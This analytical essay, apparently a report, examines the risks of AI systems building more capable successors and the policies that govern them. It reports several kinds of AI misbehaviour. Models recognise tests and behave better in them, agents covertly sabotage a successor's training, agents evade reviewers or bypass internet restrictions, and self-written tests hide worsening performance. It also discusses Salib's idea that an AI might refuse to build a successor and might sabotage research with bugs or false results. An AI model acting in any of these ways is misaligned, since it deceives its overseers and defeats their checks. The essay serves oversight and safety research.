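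Further evolution on a clean benchmark didn't remove the instruction, but it disappeared in a run whose benchmark explicitly penalised the vulnerability. Removing the cause of a fault may therefore not be enough to remove the fault, and designing a test that does remove it requires knowing what to look for. The fault in this experiment was a readable instruction, and a similar fault in a network's weights would be much harder to find.

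Faults can also arise without an attack. Pu and colleagues report that a web agent became more prone to unsafe actions after it stored its experience of completing harmless tasks. Storing experience of refusals made it safer but caused it to refuse more legitimate requests. Wyllie and colleagues (2024) followed ten generations of training on generated data in an experiment with photographs of faces, and found that accuracy gaps between groups of people grew.

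### The arithmetic of 20 generations

Suppose that 2% of accepted successors carry a new fault that the tests missed. If the faults are independent, the chance that 20 generations in a row are clean is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

That leaves a one in three chance of at least one fault in 20 generations. If each fault lasted only one generation, the developer could expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 faulty generations. If all later generations inherited each fault, the expected number would be about 3.7, and the chance that the twentieth generation is faulty would be 33% instead of 2%.

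Independence is a doubtful assumption, because the generations probably have similar training data and go through the same tests. At the other extreme, there might be a 2% chance that every generation has the same fault and that the tests can't detect it. Leaving inheritance aside, the two cases compare like this:

| | Independent faults | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given generation is faulty | 2% | 2% |
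| Chance that all 20 are clean | 67% | 98% |
| Chance that all 20 are faulty | Practically zero | 2% |

A shared blind spot makes a completely clean record more likely than the 67% figure implies, but it also makes total failure possible. Neither returning to an earlier version nor using an older generation to check a newer one would help.

The 2% figure is hard to establish. A developer would have to estimate it from faults that people discovered after accepting a successor, and that estimate would leave out any fault that no test can detect. Even if the true rate is 2% for known kinds of fault, it might be 100% for a kind that nobody has imagined.

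Discovering faults later helps if people can repair them. Suppose each inherited fault has a 50% chance of being discovered and repaired in every following generation. The chance that generation 20 is faulty then falls from 33% to about 4%, or to about 15% if the chance of discovery and repair is only 10%. But the chance that there was a fault at some point is still 33%, and the faulty system may have done damage or influenced its successors in the meantime.

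Finding a fault late is also evidence that the acceptance tests are worse than people thought. If each generation had a 2% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance of three or more such faults in 20 generations would be 0.7%, so a developer who finds three should doubt the 2% estimate. Gong and colleagues point out that a newly discovered failure may have existed in earlier versions. The developer should run the new test on every saved generation to find out when the fault first appeared and whether every generation has it.

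A developer can also set a limit on error for the whole series. To keep the total chance of accepting a bad successor to at most 5% over 20 generations, it could allow each test an error rate of 0.25%. This limit holds even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. Pu and colleagues describe a method called SGM that divides an error allowance this way. The limit still depends on each test's true error rate being no higher than assumed, and a blind spot could make it higher.

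A test also gets weaker with repeated use, because the builder can learn from the results. Another method in the same survey, REUSE, limits this by revealing only whether a candidate passed. Twenty yes-or-no results carry at most 20 bits of information, but the builder could learn a lot about the test from 20 detailed reports.

### When the system recognises a test

All of these figures assume that the successor behaves the same way in tests and in use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found evidence against this. Their paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, cut the rate of these actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test, and further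 experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert actions. The training may therefore have improved the models' behaviour in use by less than these rates suggest.

A successor can look safer in tests just because it recognises more of them. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 95% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%. If its successor recognises 99% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The successor looks five times as safe, although it behaves just as badly in real use.

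Test recognition has probably become harder to measure since 2025. Apollo and OpenAI could see signs of it because the models wrote them down. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less, so a lack of such remarks is now weaker evidence that a model hasn't recognized a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have known they were being scored, since they apparently wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

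Systems can also learn about a test while taking it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which research agents that had been told to evade review adapted to the reviewers' detailed feedback without any change to their weights.

Developers can make tests harder for a system to recognise by building them from real tasks and mixing them into ordinary use. They can also run the same task with and without hints that it is a test. A difference in behaviour is a reason to distrust the other results, but the absence of a difference doesn't prove the system is honest, because it may have recognised the test both times. Punishing a system for mentioning tests would be a mistake. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that penalising unwanted reasoning can hide it without stopping the unwanted actions.

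### Letting AI do the checking

If AI speeds up the building of successors, people will want it to speed up the checking too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper connected with Anthropic's fellows programme. They had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures in a target model, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

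The best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the model's general abilities. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the AI systems human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. For deception, the best automated method did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

Beating people's ideas in that last comparison doesn't show that AI would beat the same people if they could test and revise those ideas with equal computing power. The study also dealt with failures that public benchmarks already measure, as its title indicates. Judging an opaque successor includes looking for failures that nobody has described, and success on the ten known ones gives little information about that.

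The main objection to AI checking is that the checker is opaque too. It could be wrong in the same way as the system it checks, or it could be dishonest. Pu and colleagues report several experiments that make this worry concrete:

- Guo and colleagues (2026) studied systems that wrote their own tests. The tests could remain favourable while performance on sealed tests, which the systems couldn't see, got worse.
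- In a system that revised its skills and its evaluator together, researchers removed the fixed reference points for the evaluator. One of its measures then gave a pass in almost every case.
- Zhou and Sehwag (2026) tested whether AI agents could secretly sabotage the training of a successor. Some attacks succeeded while the agents continued to perform well on their assigned task. Monitors caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agents' reasoning, but still missed some.

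One reply is to use several checkers, but as with Drexler's critics, this doesn't help much unless their mistakes are independent. Gong and colleagues warn that a different verifier may have the same blind spots. The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this, because some of the agents' tricks also got past a separate panel of reviewers.

A second reply is to trust a checker's rejections more than its approvals. A checker that finds a fault can produce the input that triggers it, and people can run the successor on that input themselves instead of relying on the checker. An approval comes with no such evidence, and the checker may have missed a fault or hidden one, so AI is more useful for finding faults in a successor than for certifying it.

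The developer can also measure how good a checker is by planting known faults. If it finds 90 out of 100, the developer has some idea of how many it misses, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A weaker model, which people have more reason to trust, can also monitor a stronger one. This is one approach in AI control, a field that assumes the stronger model may be trying to defeat the safeguards. It is promising for one or two generations, but if the trusted model stays the same while successors improve, it will eventually be unable to follow what they are doing.

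### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

The analysis so far has assumed that the builder is willing to build, even if it is unreliable or hostile. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that a capable AI with goals of its own might refuse to build a more capable successor. People worry that a more capable system could pursue goals that conflict with theirs and have reason to get rid of them. An AI that creates a more capable successor would face the same danger.

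An AI might not solve this problem by trying to copy its own goals into its successor. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it may come to value bending metal because that is how it earns the reward. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would be a failure by the first AI's values. To pass on its real goals deliberately, the first AI would have to find them in its own weights, and it may be no better at that than people are.

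Turchin and Denkenberger described a similar "parent and child" problem in 2018. They noted that a parent AI would have to solve the problems of AI safety again for its child, and that either one might refuse to be switched off.

Salib also asks when an AI would act on this danger. He expects AI to become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and last to align a successor with its own goals, because recognising the risk seems easiest and alignment hardest. An AI at roughly human level would then hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a while, at least if the AI had any influence over it. People could use that time to solve alignment first.

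He also thinks AI systems might cooperate to prevent improvement more easily than people can, because there may be very few such systems at first, they might be able to inspect one another's code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices.

Salib recognises that the argument doesn't apply to tools without goals that people use to improve AI, or to an AI that has already solved alignment. Salib also notes that people might build more capable systems themselves, whatever the existing ones prefer. This last limit looks like the most important so far, because progress at Anthropic has sped up with Claude doing much of the work. Developers therefore can't count on progress levelling off, but this doesn't refute Salib, because nobody has shown that Claude has long-range goals.

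Subliminal learning suggests another gap. An AI that doesn't understand its own goals might still be able to use it to make a successor resemble itself, though the effect may not be reliable enough for a cautious AI.

Even if Salib is right, an AI's reluctance wouldn't necessarily make people safer. He suggests that such an AI might slow researchers down by adding bugs to their code, corrupting their data or producing false results. He presents this as a way AI might save people from superintelligence, but for a developer it would mean that the system was secretly sabotaging its assigned research, possibly including safety research. An AI that did agree to check a successor carefully would be checking whether the successor served the AI's own goals, which may differ from people's.

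### What a safety case would have to contain

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence and the assumptions that the argument needs. For an opaque successor, the use should be narrow. "This system is safe" is almost impossible to support, but a developer might be able to support the claim that a successor can write and test code on isolated computers for 30 days. The case would need to include:

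1. **The exact system.** This covers the weights, memory, tools and permissions, as well as any changes to the procedure that will build the next generation.
2. **The selection process.** The developer should state how many candidates the builder produced, why it kept this one and what happened to the rest.
3. **Results from sealed tests.** Neither the successor nor its builder should have had access to them. The results should include comparisons with the previous generation and with a fixed early one.
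4. **An error limit for the whole line.** The developer should say how it estimated the error rate of each test and which faults it found late.
5. **Evidence about test recognition.** A low rate of misbehaviour means little if the successor can easily distinguish the tests from real work.
6. **The independence of the checkers.** The case should list the training data, base models and information that they have in common with the successor or with one another.
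7. **A plan for stopping.** It should specify who can stop the system, what would make them do so, and how they tested the rollback.

Pu and colleagues propose that a line of successors should pass only if it meets every essential requirement at every scheduled check, so a leak of private data in generation 8 counts as a failure even if generations 1 and 20 both pass. They also recommend marking untested requirements as "not evaluated", so that readers don't mistake a gap in the evidence for a good result.

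Someone other than the developer's AI has to approve the case. Gong and colleagues argue that the authority to approve an update should be separate from the ability to propose one, and that an update to the evaluator needs approval from an authority the update can't change or replace. Approval should lapse when the developer gives the successor new permissions or changes how it builds the next generation, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

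## Deciding whether to start or continue the process

A good safety case can justify using one successor for one purpose, but it doesn't settle whether people should have AI build successors at all, or continue after the first few. Drexler assumed that decision had already been made and looked for the safest ways to use superintelligence. Company leaders and lawmakers can instead ask whether wide use has to happen, and whether it has to happen before a solution is ready.

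### Stop, slow down or carry on

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so they can't choose a superintelligence's goals. They think those goals would almost certainly be incompatible with human survival, the superintelligence would be capable enough to achieve them, and people wouldn't get a second attempt.

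Yudkowsky and Soares accept two of Drexler's conditions, that the systems are opaque and that no solution is ready. Drexler also accepts the pressure to build, whereas they want governments to overcome it. Much of their book's argument wouldn't apply to the limited systems that Drexler wants, but nobody has built one, so his plan isn't yet a good reason to go ahead.

Others want to continue more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Pachocki also argues for matching the pace of progress to confidence in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable"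 because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks people can build advanced AI safely, or why he would find out in time if they couldn't. This is a serious gap when the systems are opaque. A promise to stop is worth much more if the developer says in advance which test result would make it stop.

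The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing down isn't enough, and that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the details he revised that to 85.

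There is also a case for leaving ordinary AI-assisted research alone. Companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code and make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently, and Amodei himself calls such uses mundane. A rule against all of them would forbid a lot of normal programming, including work on security. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to legal limits because he thinks the regulator would be a single point of failure and the large companies would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

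These are good reasons to keep a rule narrow but weaker reasons to have no rule, because if safety relies on each developer's judgement, a mistake by any one of them could cause a failure.

### What a waiting period would buy

Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable new model can help improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, with an exemption for safety work.

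Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to the point of no return, waiting 14 days at each generation delays it by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. This overestimates the delay because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait, when researchers would continue with the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% faster, waiting 14 days delays them by little more than one day, and waiting 90 days by about eight. If it would make them twice as fast, the delays are 7 and 45 days.

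The rule therefore does little to slow gradual improvement but much more to slow large jumps, which are more dangerous. It also gives people some time to examine each model before that model influences the next. Fourteen days is enough to run thousands of test tasks, but probably not to confirm that an interpretability tool works on a new model. The exemption also needs monitoring, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for building AI.

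### Conitzer's game

Even a company that considers the process dangerous may go ahead because it expects others to. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer models this reasoning as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each process brings a benefit of 1 only to the player that starts it, but causes expected damage r to both players.

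Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes cause 2d. Each cell gives your payoff, then the other player's:

| | The other player starts | The other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2d, 1 − 2d | 1 − d, −d |
| You refrain | −d, 1 − d | 0, 0 |

With d at 3/4, this becomes:

| | The other player starts | The other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
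| You refrain | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If the other player starts, you lose 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by refraining. If the other player refrains, you gain 1/4 by starting and nothing by refraining. Each player therefore does better by starting, whatever the other does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players end up with −1/2 although both could have had 0.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when d is between 1/2 and 1. Starting changes your own payoff by 1 − d whatever the other player does, so you gain by starting whenever d is below 1. If both players start, each gets 1 − 2d, which is worse than if neither had started when d is above 1/2. In Conitzer's example of a lower risk, d is 1/4, so both players start and both gain 1/2. In his example of a higher risk, d is 3/2, so starting hurts you whatever the other player does, and a selfish player who understands the risk refrains.

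Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which two processes are no more dangerous than one. This could be true if such processes either always end humanity or never do. If both players start, each now gets 1 − d instead of 1 − 2d. If d is 3/2, you lose 1/2 by starting, whatever the other player does. If you refrain, you lose nothing if the other player also refrains, but 3/2 if they start, so your best choice is to do whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

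| Expected damage d | Damage adds up | Damage doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Both refrain | Stag Hunt |

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when d is between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt when d is between 1 and 2. If d is above 2, both players refrain.

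The remedy depends on which game the players are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise achieves little because each player gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, nobody wants to be the only one to start, and players mainly need confidence that the others will refrain, which inspections can provide even without penalties.

The greater the danger, the less confident you need to be that others will refrain. In the game where damage doesn't add up, refraining is better if the probability that the other player will refrain is greater than 1/d. If d is 3/2, you need to be more than 67% sure that they will, but if d is 10, more than 10% is enough. "They'll do it anyway" is therefore a weak excuse for someone who thinks the danger is very large, unless they are almost certain that the others will go ahead.

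More players make coordination harder. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is only 59%. This is too low when d is 3/2, even though each rival is quite trustworthy.

Conitzer illustrates the Stag Hunt with two people who rent a house that may be extremely flammable, which either of them could burn down by lighting candles. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in this situation if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and then only large ones became available. AI companies may be in a similar position, since they are used to everyone pushing ahead.

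The game simplifies most by assuming that both players face the same d and know it. If your rival thinks d is 1/4 and you think it is 3/2, your rival will start whether or not you promise to refrain. Only better evidence about the danger, or a government that can stop the rival, would change that.

Thezvi wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. In the game, the question is whether it is better for neither player to start than for both to start. Someone who answers no doesn't need to mention rivals, because they would want to build AI anyway. Someone who answers yes should be working hard on an agreement.

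### Why nobody can agree on the conditions

In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. His working group had to list specific, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions.

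Some of the conditions were fairly practical, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer thinks was meant seriously, was to make sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as recursive self-improvement. AI might do all the work while people only supply hardware and approve each step, but their approval could become meaningless. Conitzer compares this with a judge who sees that a computer has labelled a defendant "high-risk" and hesitates to disagree. It would be harder still to disagree with a superhuman system arguing that its more capable successor is safe.

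He thinks the deeper reason was that people were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out, but if it took off, he distinguishes three levels:

1. A much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems easily but affects the physical world only through existing connections.
2. AI that acts in the physical world by itself, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in ways that people can understand.
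3. AI that understands the world in a fundamentally different way, so that people see things changing but can't follow what is happening. Asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book hints at the third level. The AI comes to think in a language whose content differs from ours, so safeguards meant to detect bad thoughts miss them. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that elections and long-term drug studies will take as long as they do now. Conitzer reads this as a much milder outcome. He doesn't know how anyone could argue that the second level is likely and the third is not.

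A decision-maker should therefore say which level a proposed condition is meant for. Better computer security helps mainly at the first level. Drexler's limits on knowledge and resources would be useful at the first two levels, where people can still check a design or an answer. At the third level, people could still limit what a system receives, but they couldn't judge whether acting on its output was safe.

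Conitzer would want a coherent way of thinking about these outcomes before anyone proceeds. He also doubts that AI can keep later AI safe, at least without people. If developers fully automate safety research, the system they build to do it is their last piece of safety work, so they have to get it right. Drexler hopes that superintelligence could help people manage superintelligence, but this objection applies to his proposal unless people keep making the judgements themselves.

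### Could safety measures make things worse?

Drexler expects transitional measures to buy time. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that time might make the eventual disaster bigger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb but won't stop her falling. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because she would fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has four premises:

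1. A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse you expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

Together, these premises imply that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. They expect most readers to want to reject the conclusion, and ask which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

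An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety can improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety takes far more precision than causing harm, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will ever be zero, but they don't show that failure is certain. A measure that substantially lowers the chance of ever failing could easily be worth having.

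Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people, and that it may also change the timing of failures. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, from 2 units in year 1 to 32 in year 5. If mitigation moves a failure from year 5 to an even chance of year 3 or year 7, the average date stays the same, but the expected damage, before subtracting whatever mitigation prevents, rises from 32 to (8 + 128)/2 = 68.

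The most important reply for Drexler is that the first failure isn't the only one. An AI disaster might not end AI development the way a fall ends a climb. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be a larger one. They accept this, but point out that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing the smaller disasters might also make AI look safe, attract investment and bring about the worst disaster sooner.

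The disagreement then depends on two probabilities. Suppose a small disaster will kill 10,000 people and a later, large one will kill a million. If the small one has a 10% chance of shocking people into preventing the large one, the expected toll is 10,000 + 900,000 = 910,000. If a safety measure prevents the small disaster and also cuts the chance of the large one by 20%, the expected toll is 800,000, so the measure is worth having. If it cuts that chance by only 5%, the expected toll is 950,000, which is higher than without the measure.

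A measure that prevents only minor failures could do harm, while one that also works against major failures probably helps. Training a model to behave well in tests may be more like a climber's chalk, since it removes the embarrassing failures that would have made people cautious. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock face might be a good idea, because the climber can also grab them as she falls. Metering knowledge and restarting systems are more like handles, because they limit what a system can do even after it has started to misbehave.

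People do seem to learn something from minor failures. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of the developments that had made its work on safeguards more urgent. But OpenAI had not learned enough to stop another of its agents from getting round internet restrictions during training in September.

The climber argument is also a reason for developers to write down, before adopting a safeguard, what they will do with the extra confidence. If they will use the safeguard to justify building a more capable system, they should compare that system, with the safeguard, against the less capable one without it.

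### What the companies' rules require

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks, in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In April, it clarified that the policy's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not a doubling in researchers' productivity.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company can meet the current threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect the doubling, on a trend that seems likely to accelerate further. Expectations count because benchmark scores arrive only after the research behind them is finished.

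On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, having earlier said that it might soon do so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the safety document for its model Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since Anthropic was describing the whole company to investors and a single model in the safety document. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

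Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy sets out plans to:

- record critical AI development work, and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems
- carry out ambitious security research
- assess models' alignment with interpretability tools and adversarial tests
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined
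- describe its progress in risk reports that are subject to outside review.

The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The April update confirms that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is much weaker than being required to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the February rewrite abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks.

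The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* looks stricter on paper. It defines two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. The requirement during development matters for AI that builds AI, because a developer could use such a model internally for months without selling it.

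*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises how the company's framework handles self-improvement. The threshold refers to a superhuman research scientist, but the framework doesn't specify how to recognise one or which safeguards would be good enough. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI would therefore decide by itself whether it had reached the threshold for its strictest rules.

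OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so an analyst should check the date on any copy of the framework.

Both policies leave the main decision to the company, and neither lets an outsider stop a successor. Amodei's proposed law would go further, with independent audits and embedded evaluators who have much the same access as employees. Thezvi supports both measures but expects companies to find ways around a vague audit requirement. He also reports that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

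### Whether companies can hold back

The pauses of 2026 offer some evidence on Drexler's claim that pressure ensures wide use. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after the agent bypassed the internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

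Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

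These decisions show that pressure doesn't determine every release date. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

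Releases in the same months also show how strong the pressure is. By 17 November, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a headline in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in the month it announced its pause. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

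All of these pauses were short, and the companies kept using and selling their existing models throughout. Nobody has tested whether a leading company can give up a large commercial advantage for a year, or whether its rivals would follow. On this evidence, a decision-maker can expect companies to delay a model for weeks when they see a specific problem. A longer stop would probably need an agreement or a law. In June, Anthropic asked the industry to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Conitzer's game suggests working on inspections now, because companies have little reason to stop if they expect their rivals to carry on.
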